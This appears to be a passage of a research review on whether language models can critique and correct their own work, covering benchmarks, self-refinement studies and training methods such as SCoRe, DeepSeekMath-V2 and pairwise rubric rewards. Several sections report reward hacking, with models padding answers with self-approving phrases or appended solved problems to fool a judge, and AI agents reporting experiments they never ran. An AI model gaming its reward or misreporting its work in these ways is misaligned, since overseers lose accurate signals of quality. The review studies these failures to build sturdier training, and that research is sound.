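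Newer work uses the same principle, including the 2026 method by Jin and colleagues, which checks one visible feature of a medical image at a time. But asking questions separately only stops the model from copying its draft and doesn't correct a false belief. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for fields such as engineering, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information. Its method combines self-checking with retrieved documents.

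### Adding a search engine

Review that uses search is no longer intrinsic, but search can supply facts the model never learned, so it helps in the first regime, where unaided review is useless. Claim-by-claim checking works well with search because questions like "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" are already good search queries.

A model with a search tool still has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement by a company that tests AI models, describes a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will find nothing useful, however good the search engine is.

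A model that uses search also has to judge what it finds. Davidson and colleagues did not test search, but they point out that a model needs verification skills to choose among retrieved answers, and that language models write more and more of the available sources. An outdated page could mislead a model that accepts both an old and a new answer, so the checking question should include a date and the model should compare the dates of its sources.

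A model that can choose when to search must first detect that it may not have the answer. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong birthplace, it may never look up the correct one.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both a model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, so older scores are not directly comparable with newer ones.

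The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rates for leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in October, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

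A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

The rate measures how willing a model is to answer when it doesn't know. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

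None of these figures measures self-critique, because the test does not ask the model to review its answers. How often a model guesses may not predict whether it would withdraw or defend its wrong answers when asked to review them. To measure self-critique, researchers would have to ask the model to review every answer and count how many wrong and right answers it withdrew.

Withdrawing a wrong answer raises the net score by as much as withdrawing a right one lowers it. On the 2013 basketball games, GPT-5.4 rejected 88% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A reviewer with those rates would withdraw about 11 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions from a model with Fable's results, lowering the net score by about 5 points. If the model instead answered 40 questions correctly and 36 wrongly, the same reviewer would withdraw about 32 wrong answers and 8 right ones, raising the net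 score by about 24 points.

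## Writing, philosophical argument and research judgement

A reply in a conversation, a definition of friendship or a plan for an experiment can be good in many ways, and competent people may disagree about which version is best. These tasks have no single correct answer, unlike a question about a basketball game's final score, which has one even if the model can't recall it. To test self-critique on such work, researchers need a substitute for an answer key, such as readers' preferences, experts' verdicts or planted errors.

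### Drafts that readers prefer

Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points in *Self-Refine*, but the gain varied widely between tasks. The table gives the gain in percentage points for each of the three models they tested. In sentiment reversal, the model rewrites a review so that it expresses the opposite opinion.

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
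|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Comparisons won | +27.2 | +19.8 | +49.2 |
| Sentiment reversal | Comparisons won | +21.6 | +31.8 | +32.4 |
| Acronyms | Comparisons won | +14.8 | +10.0 | +25.6 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables | +13.9 | +35.4 | +28.8 |
| Sentences using given concepts | Concepts covered | +9.0 | +23.0 | +30.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | +8.2 | +3.6 | +8.7 |
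| Mathematics | Problems solved | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The gains in the first three rows look larger than they are. A judge compared each first draft with its revision, and each version's score is the share of comparisons it won. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% and its first drafts won 25.4%, a gain of 49.2 points. Two equally good drafts would each win half, so the revisions did about 25 points better than an even split. That is a clear win, but it is not comparable to a 49-point rise in the share of mathematics problems solved, and an average over all seven tasks mixes the two kinds of score.

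On mathematics, the models failed to detect their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, and the gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. A first draft of a dialogue reply can almost always be improved, so a reviewer that finds fault with every draft will often be right, but in mathematics such a reviewer would spoil many correct solutions.

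The content of the feedback mattered more for some writing tasks than for others. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% when it revised without any. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% on its first drafts, 48.0% when it revised without feedback and 56.4% with specific feedback, so nearly half of the gain came from trying again.

Readers can prefer one text to another even when it is no more accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains no information about the game, so the revision describes the reflexes it requires and asks whether the user has played before. Most readers would probably find this more engaging. If the revision had also given a wrong date for the sport's Olympic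 debut, many would still have preferred it, because the date would make the reply seem more informative and few people would check it.

GPT-4 judged many of the comparisons. Its preferences correlated with people's at 68% to 82%, depending on the task. Self-preference can't easily explain why GPT-4 favoured its own revisions, because it had written both drafts. But a judge may reward the qualities that the same model's feedback had just recommended, whether or not readers care about them. The more recent story-writing experiment by Motwani and colleagues also relied on a model's judgements.

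### Definitions and counterexamples

Philosophers have a more definite way to criticise a definition. They look for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. If you shouldn't, the definition needs revising.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) automated this exchange in *The Counterexample Game*. They started with short definitions of 20 concepts, such as a friend as "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 1,200 cycles, and a random mix of three models from different companies played 6,000 more.

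Five people (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) judged 60 of the counterexamples Opus had written. On average, they accepted 32% as valid. Opus accepted 60% of the same set.

The next table compares the verdicts. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

| Judges compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and the majority of the people | 68% | 0.42 |
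| Opus and one person | 57–72% | 0.23–0.46 |
| Two people | 57–78% | 0.10–0.38 |

Opus agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. But in 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and a person disagreed, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. These counts imply that Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a given person accepted, and 47% of those the person rejected. Discarding everything Opus rejected would therefore have raised the share of counterexamples that people considered valid from 32% to only 47%.

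One such false acceptance involved a counterexample to a definition of "game", in which children play make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this is not a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. In an easier case, all the judges agreed that a stressed professional poker player refutes the claim that a game is an activity done for fun.

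The loop produced most of its useful work at the start. Opus rated 69% of the counterexamples to the original definitions as valid, but only 17–30% of those from the sixth round on. In the 50-round mixed-model chains, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings for accuracy rose a little over the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made no difference.

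Some revisions also undid earlier ones. In the chains about experts, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. A model can keep finding fault with whichever version it sees, much as it can switch between two answers to a factual question.

The protocol probably made this worse. One prompt asked for a case that the definition would misclassify, which presupposes that there is one, and the next told the model to revise. No step allowed a model to conclude that the definition already handled the case. When Opus judged the counterexamples from its own chains separately, it rejected 64% of them. A loop that included this check before each repair would have avoided many needless changes, but it would still have let through cases like the make-believe game.

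The experiment also shows that a model's approval of a criticism means little when the same kind of model wrote it. Opus wrote the make-believe case and then accepted it, and only people's verdicts revealed that it was too lenient. The flat accuracy ratings came from Opus alone, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with people. If Opus favours long definitions, as Drucker and Mahowald suspect models may, accuracy could actually have fallen.

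The researchers did not have people play the same game, so it is unclear whether philosophers would have improved the definitions over 50 quick rounds. The models are also about a year old. The comparison with human judges would be the most useful part to repeat with a newer model, and it needs only 60 items and a few hours of an expert's time.

### Errors in research papers

A research paper mixes claims that a reviewer can check with claims that call for judgement. Suppose a paper reports, from a regression on census data, that a policy raised employment by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. A reviewer can check whether each of these details is right, but has to judge whether the policy was worth studying.

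In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) studied the part of research judgement that can be checked. They had used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers about the effects of policies and needed to know whether the results could be trusted. They therefore listed error types in the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark that measures how many such errors a model finds in a paper.

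The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall, the share of errors found, fell when a paper contained several. Even if recall stayed constant, the chance of finding every error would fall as the number of errors rose. A model with an independent five-in-six chance of catching each error would catch all five errors in a paper only about 40% of the time. With a 99% chance for each error, it would catch all five about 95% of the time.

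Recall also leaves out false alarms, which are captured by precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott evaluated precision with an expert's help, but on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the precision results and the record recall come from different models. The models' confidence was too poorly calibrated to show when a person could skip the check.

The planted errors come from the codebook, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a model would find a type of error that the codebook omits. They also leave out misunderstandings that run through a whole paper, such as a misread policy that leads to the wrong data and a matching explanation. The multiplication and Sudoku experiments showed that a model can catch most planted errors and still miss most of its own.

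The verifier's results on the 1,000 generated papers are also hard to interpret. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that the verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of them and rated none error-free. The papers may be that bad, but a reviewer that finds errors in every paper, sound or not, would produce a similar result.

*The Economist* also had the company Refine review 100 papers from leading economics journals, using several models and a human check for serious errors. Refine found 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Most of the issues concerned interpretation or mismatches between tables and text. An author might want to fix those, but their number is weak evidence of whether the main result is right.

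Real errors that expert reviewers missed are a harder test. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, gave several models four published theory papers, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. He concluded that a competent economist with a leading model can do better than current peer review, but that the models could not yet refute the papers alone. They made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but a person still had to suspect it first. Four papers are a small sample, and the experiments date from June 2026, so newer models may do better.

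A model instructed to attack an argument can sometimes find errors without being told what to suspect. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a case in which Claude proposed results about a grading scheme and OpenAI's Codex tried to disprove them. Codex caught three false claims that Claude would otherwise have presented as theorems. One was that the scheme leaves incentives unchanged in every sample, when this holds only on average. The paper notes that a single example cannot show how often such attacks succeed. Because the reviewer was another company's model, the example also does not show that Claude would have caught these errors itself.

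Older models did much worse on published work. In a comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the social science results and found fewer errors of every kind than human teams, with or without AI assistance. Human teams with AI assistance tended to find fewer major errors than those without it. The 37% figure is out of date, but the difference between the human teams suggests that a capable assistant may lead people to check less carefully.

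Some faults can't be detected from the finished paper alone. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on an assessment of 135 papers written by AI agents. The assessment found integrity defects in 114 of them and pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript. If an agent reports an experiment it never ran, the text may still be consistent, and a reviewer would need the code and logs to discover that the experiment never happened.

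### Choosing experiments

Research requires deciding what to try and how to interpret the results before there is a paper to check. The evidence on this kind of judgement seems to conflict.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of four leading companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. When progress was easy to verify, for example when optimising a program, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement.

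By October, a model was choosing experiments more efficiently than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to propose the next one. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers compared the models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 experts working under the same conditions.

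The study measured the amount of computation needed to reach a given score. A researcher who needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in the seven months between METR's assessment and the study, so progress may explain part of the difference between their findings.

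The choice of tasks probably explains another part. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify, and scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes, so the model received reliable outside information after each experiment. This is closer to an agent running tests on its code than to a model rereading its own research plan.

To see how much the score helped, the researchers withheld it on four of the problems, along with the data used to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had the score, so 0.54 underestimates how the model would compare with experts working without it. Both models built their own tests to replace the score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain.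 Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Even with the score, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts measured this variation first and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If two identical runs can differ by 0.5 points, a model that keeps every gain of 0.2 points will adopt many changes that do nothing.

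Reviewing a plan before running it depends on predicting what will happen. The researchers tested this on 1,173 experiments from the earlier attempts, giving each model an experiment's description and the scores of the experiments before it. The best models closed about half of the gap between a naive guess that repeats the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A model can already rule out some weak experiments before they are run, but it would often be wrong about which of two reasonable ones will do better.

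More thinking between experiments may help. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep generating text while an experiment ran, and it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in the ordinary set-up, at 53% greater total cost. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved its choices.

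TasteVal also gives researchers the problem to work on, so it does not measure whether a model can tell a worthwhile question from a dull one. The researchers labelled 540 model solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this doesn't suggest that the models were less original than people on these problems.

### Which parts a model can review

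The best evidence on AI review of research is for recalculation. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the calculations in 4,452 published packages of data and code. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial, but a person can confirm it by running the same code. A model can check its own paper the same way, as long as it reruns the analysis instead of rereading the description.

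A current model is also useful for searching a paper for known types of error. The CRED results justify using one to list possible errors for a person or a program to check, but not letting it rewrite its paper every time it flags one. The results also don't show how many of its own naturally occurring errors a model would find.

A second draft is often worth having for style and tone, because readers can keep the first if the revision is worse. Revisions that add facts or change an argument need a separate check, since the evidence that revision helps is based on what judges liked. There is less evidence for using self-critique on philosophical arguments. One or two rounds of counterexamples can expose the flaws in a simple definition, but someone other than the model should decide which counterexamples are valid.

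The evidence is weakest for the choice of research questions. A study mentioned in Cowen's excerpt from *The Economist* compared AI-generated economics papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas, not their execution. In another study, an AI referee graded 981 AI papers and 41 human papers on qualities such as the novelty of their questions. Such grades would be more informative if researchers had first shown that the referee's judgments of novelty match experts' judgments or predict which papers others later build on.

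## Training models to review themselves

Developers trained most of the models discussed so far to answer questions, and any skill at reviewing was a by-product. Developers can also train models to review their own answers. This training makes self-critique useful on more tasks if it raises the recovery rate or lowers the harm rate, because either change raises the break-even accuracy. Self-critique becomes less useful if the training only improves the first answers.

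### Why imitating corrections is not enough

A simple way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it to imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. One version, STaR, used the model's own successful revisions as examples. Another, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples with two right answers, so that the model would learn to leave right answers alone.

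The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method the researchers developed. The last three columns are calculated from their counts of repaired and spoiled answers on 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer | After review | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 24% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% | 25% |
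| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 62% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 86% |

When imitation helped, it was mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It barely raised the recovery rate, and after Pair-SFT with the extra examples, the review didn't change whether any answer was right or wrong.

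Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the examples contain mistakes from an earlier version of the model. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The small models that learned from planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku had a similar weakness. The second cause is that a model can imitate most of the examples well enough by writing a good answer and then repeating it. The trained models often made no edits.

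The untrained model lost 11.2 points partly because the review prompt suggested that there might be an error due to "lack of understanding of the question". With the *Self-Refine* prompts, the same model lost only 1.0 point. Training therefore helped partly by stopping the model from overreacting to this hint.

### SCoRe: a reward for improving between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a first answer and a revision for each problem, and the reward depends on whether they are right. The model therefore always trains on its own current mistakes. But repeating a right answer gets the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the model can still learn not to revise. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning, both answers became more accurate, but the improvement from first answer to revision did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its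 answers.

SCoRe prevents this with two stages of training. The first stage rewards only the revision and uses a penalty to keep the first answers close to those of the original model. Because the first answers can hardly improve, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the revision also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for the revision − reward for the first answer)

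A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of α, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and there is no bonus or penalty if the score stays the same. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. If the scores for both answers and the bonus are added together, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 1 + α, more than the 2 points for two right answers. That could encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, but there is no sign of this on MATH, where first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus.

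In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On review, it replaces 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, multiplies to get 24, and correctly gives the remainder as 3. The second attempt uses an easier calculation instead of repeating the one that went wrong.

On the 500 test problems, review corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 4.4 points. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Training on single answers alone produced the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%, but review then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

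Combining SCoRe's revisions with voting also worked better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 answers that the model had each revised once raised it by 10.5. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to reread the drafts. SCoRe also needs an answer key, though only during training, and the researchers trained it for only one round of review.

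Other training on self-critique has produced smaller gains. *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) had models question the steps of their solutions and rewarded them for right answers and repairs. The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary prompting, but the detailed results on GSM8K show only 0.2 to 2.7.

### Training to solve and training to judge

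In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each judging batch were wrong, so a model could not do well by approving them all.

The models then judged another model's solutions. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, training to solve left accuracy at about 46%, while training to judge raised it to 62%. For the 3-billion version, training to solve lowered accuracy from 60% to 55%, and training to judge raised it to 66%. But the 7-billion version improved about equally with either kind of training, so larger models may not have the same problem.

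Training the models to judge answers also taught them to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training to solve problems, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3%. The researchers left out problems the model had always answered wrongly, so it had little practice at judging work on problems beyond its abilities.

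*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examined how training on checkable tasks affects a model's judgement of its own work. It started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning to one kind of task or to all five kinds at once. Each resulting model judged whether its own answers were right, from either the final answer alone or the full working.

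The table shows the results for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AIME: correct answers | Judged from answer | Judged from working | IFEval: correct answers | Judged from answer | Judged from working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
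| Mathematics | 77.7 | 81.2 | 93.8 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 64.2 |
| Instruction following | 67.8 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 61.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 76.7 | 95.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| All five kinds at once | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 93.5 | 80.5 | 27.5 |

Seeing the model's working usually helped the judge in mathematics, where a final number reveals little about how the model reached it, but usually made the judge worse at assessing instruction following. According to the paper, this is because the working often states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge approves the plan without noticing that the response has four.

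Wrongly approving bad responses can't be the main reason for the lowest score. The model trained on all five kinds of task got 93.5% of its IFEval responses right, so these approvals could lower its score by at most 6.5 points. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, the model must have rejected most of its good responses or given many verdicts that the program could not read.

Trained models that did better on the tasks tended to judge themselves more accurately from their final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but less accurately from their working (−0.53). But a judge that approves everything also becomes more accurate as the answers improve. Before reinforcement learning, the model's verdicts on AIME answers were 16.9 points more accurate than approving everything. After training on mathematics, that margin fell to 3.5 points, even though the verdicts had become more accurate. The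 positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that training made the models better at recognising their errors.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a reward for honest self-assessment

SCoRe's reward requires a final answer to check, but a proof may not have one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier that scores each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs for the training data, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to theirs.

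A verifier could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's written criticisms, and trained a meta-verifier to do the same by checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After they added its rating to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than from better criticism.

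The proof generator had a weakness of its own. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both the proof and the assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score, and the meta-verifier rates the quality of the assessment. A response in the wrong format receives zero reward. The table shows the reward assuming the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

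| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When its proof is flawed, the generator earns more reward for admitting this than for claiming the proof is correct, and still more for fixing it. By finding and repairing a minor error before it finishes, it can raise its reward from 0.62 to 1.

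As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had it examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. If no examination found a genuine fault, they labelled the proof correct. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements when checked. The process could still teach the verifier to approve a kind of error that it misses every time.

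For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a certain error, the error would go undetected only about 0.1% of the time. But an error would still go undetected if the model repeated the same misunderstanding in every check.

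Human experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

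These results show that the whole system works well, but not how much self-critique contributes. In a separate test, the model revised its proofs over up to eight attempts, stopping when it gave itself full marks, and the proofs improved. The researchers scored those proofs with their own verifier, whose scores they had also used to train the generator. They did not report how many correct proofs the revisions made wrong, so we can't calculate a break-even accuracy.

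### Rewards that rise while quality falls

A model can provide its own reward by judging its answers, without expert labels or an answer key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K this way. The same model answered "Is the answer correct?" after each solution, and the reward rose with the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy went from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as with an answer key. Part of the gain probably came from learning the required answer format.

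When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These phrases made the judge more likely to output "Yes" without improving the answer.

A few known answers can protect training better than several additional judges. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found patterns that most of them approved. Giving the judge the right answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10%.

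Models have found other ways to exploit a judge. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model added an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its solution. The judge marked the added problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to almost zero. This happened when the format rules did not require each response to end with a single final answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem with models trained to predict what a computer environment will return. Predictions that included self-praise could earn higher marks, so fixed rules now determine part of the reward.

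Developers can also limit what the judge sees. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model judges its own responses against written guidelines for its behaviour. The judge sees the response but not the reasoning behind it, and each verdict covers a single criterion. This stops one good quality from influencing the verdict on another, but the judge can still be wrong about the criterion.

The training reward can't show whether any of these measures worked. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point about rubrics, whose scores are bound to rise when a model trains on them. To check whether the answers had improved, the researchers had two models from other families score them without the rubric.

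### Rubric Curriculum RL: comparing drafts on one criterion at a time

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to train a model on a fixed list of criteria. Motwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on short fiction. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's stories were not consistently better than the untrained model's. They repeated more phrases and sometimes contained stray symbols mid-sentence.

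The untrained model had some useful judgement to build on. In the best-of-N test described earlier, choosing between just two drafts was enough to produce a gain. Motwani and colleagues show that the gap for two drafts is the product of two factors:

gap(2) = average difference in quality × skill of the judge

Skill here is the judge's probability of choosing the better draft minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose half of a model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and the other half have a quality of 0.4. Two random drafts then differ by 0.2 on average. If the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, its skill is 0.25 and the gap is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

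Motwani and colleagues also prove that, for a small, idealised training step, average quality rises by about half the gap multiplied by the size of the step. This explains how training on a model's own judgements can fail. The model stops improving when its drafts become too similar or the judge can no longer tell which is better. Training makes the drafts worse if they start to exploit the judge's mistakes, because the judge's skill then becomes negative.

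Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is meant to avoid this. A frozen copy of the original model judges every pair among eight drafts, and each draft's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The average reward is therefore always one half, so the model can't raise it by making every draft more flattering to the judge. But a bias in the judge can still help one draft beat another.

The researchers also add the criteria one at a time. For fiction, they start with whether the story follows the prompt and add a new criterion, such as plot or dialogue, every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, overall quality peaked at about that point and then declined, while the score for the criterion kept rising. The order mattered little, since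 three random orders did at least as well.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, without knowing which model had written each story. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. These results do not show how much readers would prefer the new method to a fixed rubric, which was not part of the comparison.

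The next table separates the effect of pairwise comparison from that of adding criteria gradually. The fiction column gives the share of comparisons won against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as judge. The other columns show how much scores improved on HealthBench and on its "consensus" subset, where several medical professionals confirmed each criterion.

| Training | Fiction | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus |
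|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparison | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing drafts in pairs, and most of the gain on HealthBench came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to score directly. A judge can check whether a response lists a drug's side effects without comparing it with another response, but a plot is hard to score meaningfully on its own.

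The choice of judge also affected the result. On another writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but scored them slightly lower on average than the untrained model's (40.0 versus 40.8). The method also takes a lot of compute when there are many drafts. With eight drafts and 13 criteria, the judge has to make 364 comparisons for every prompt.

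### How far the gains extend

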